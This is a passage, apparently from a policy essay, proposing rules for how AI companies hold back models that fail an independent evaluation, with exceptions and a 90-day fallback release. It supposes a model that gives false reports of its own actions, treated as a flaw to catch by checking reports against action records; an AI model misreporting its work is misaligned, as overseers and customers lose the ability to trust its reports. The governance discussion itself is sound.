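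Counting a missed deadline as a failure removes the incentive not to look for the flaw. The rule also holds each company to a fixed number, so if every model fails, every company has to hold its model back. A company whose model passes can release it on schedule, which rewards the company for having avoided the flaw.

The most difficult exception concerns developers outside the agreement. If one of them releases a comparable model with the same flaw, the companies that are waiting will want to be exempted. The rule could allow this only if the evaluator confirms the facts, finds that waiting no longer reduces the harm and publishes its reasons. These conditions resemble those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, except that the evaluator decides whether they are met, rather than the company asking for the exception.

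The companies also need a plan in case nobody finds a fix. After 90 days, the evaluator could allow a limited release to customers who check the model's reports against a record of its actions. The model would still give false reports, but those customers would have a good chance of catching them.
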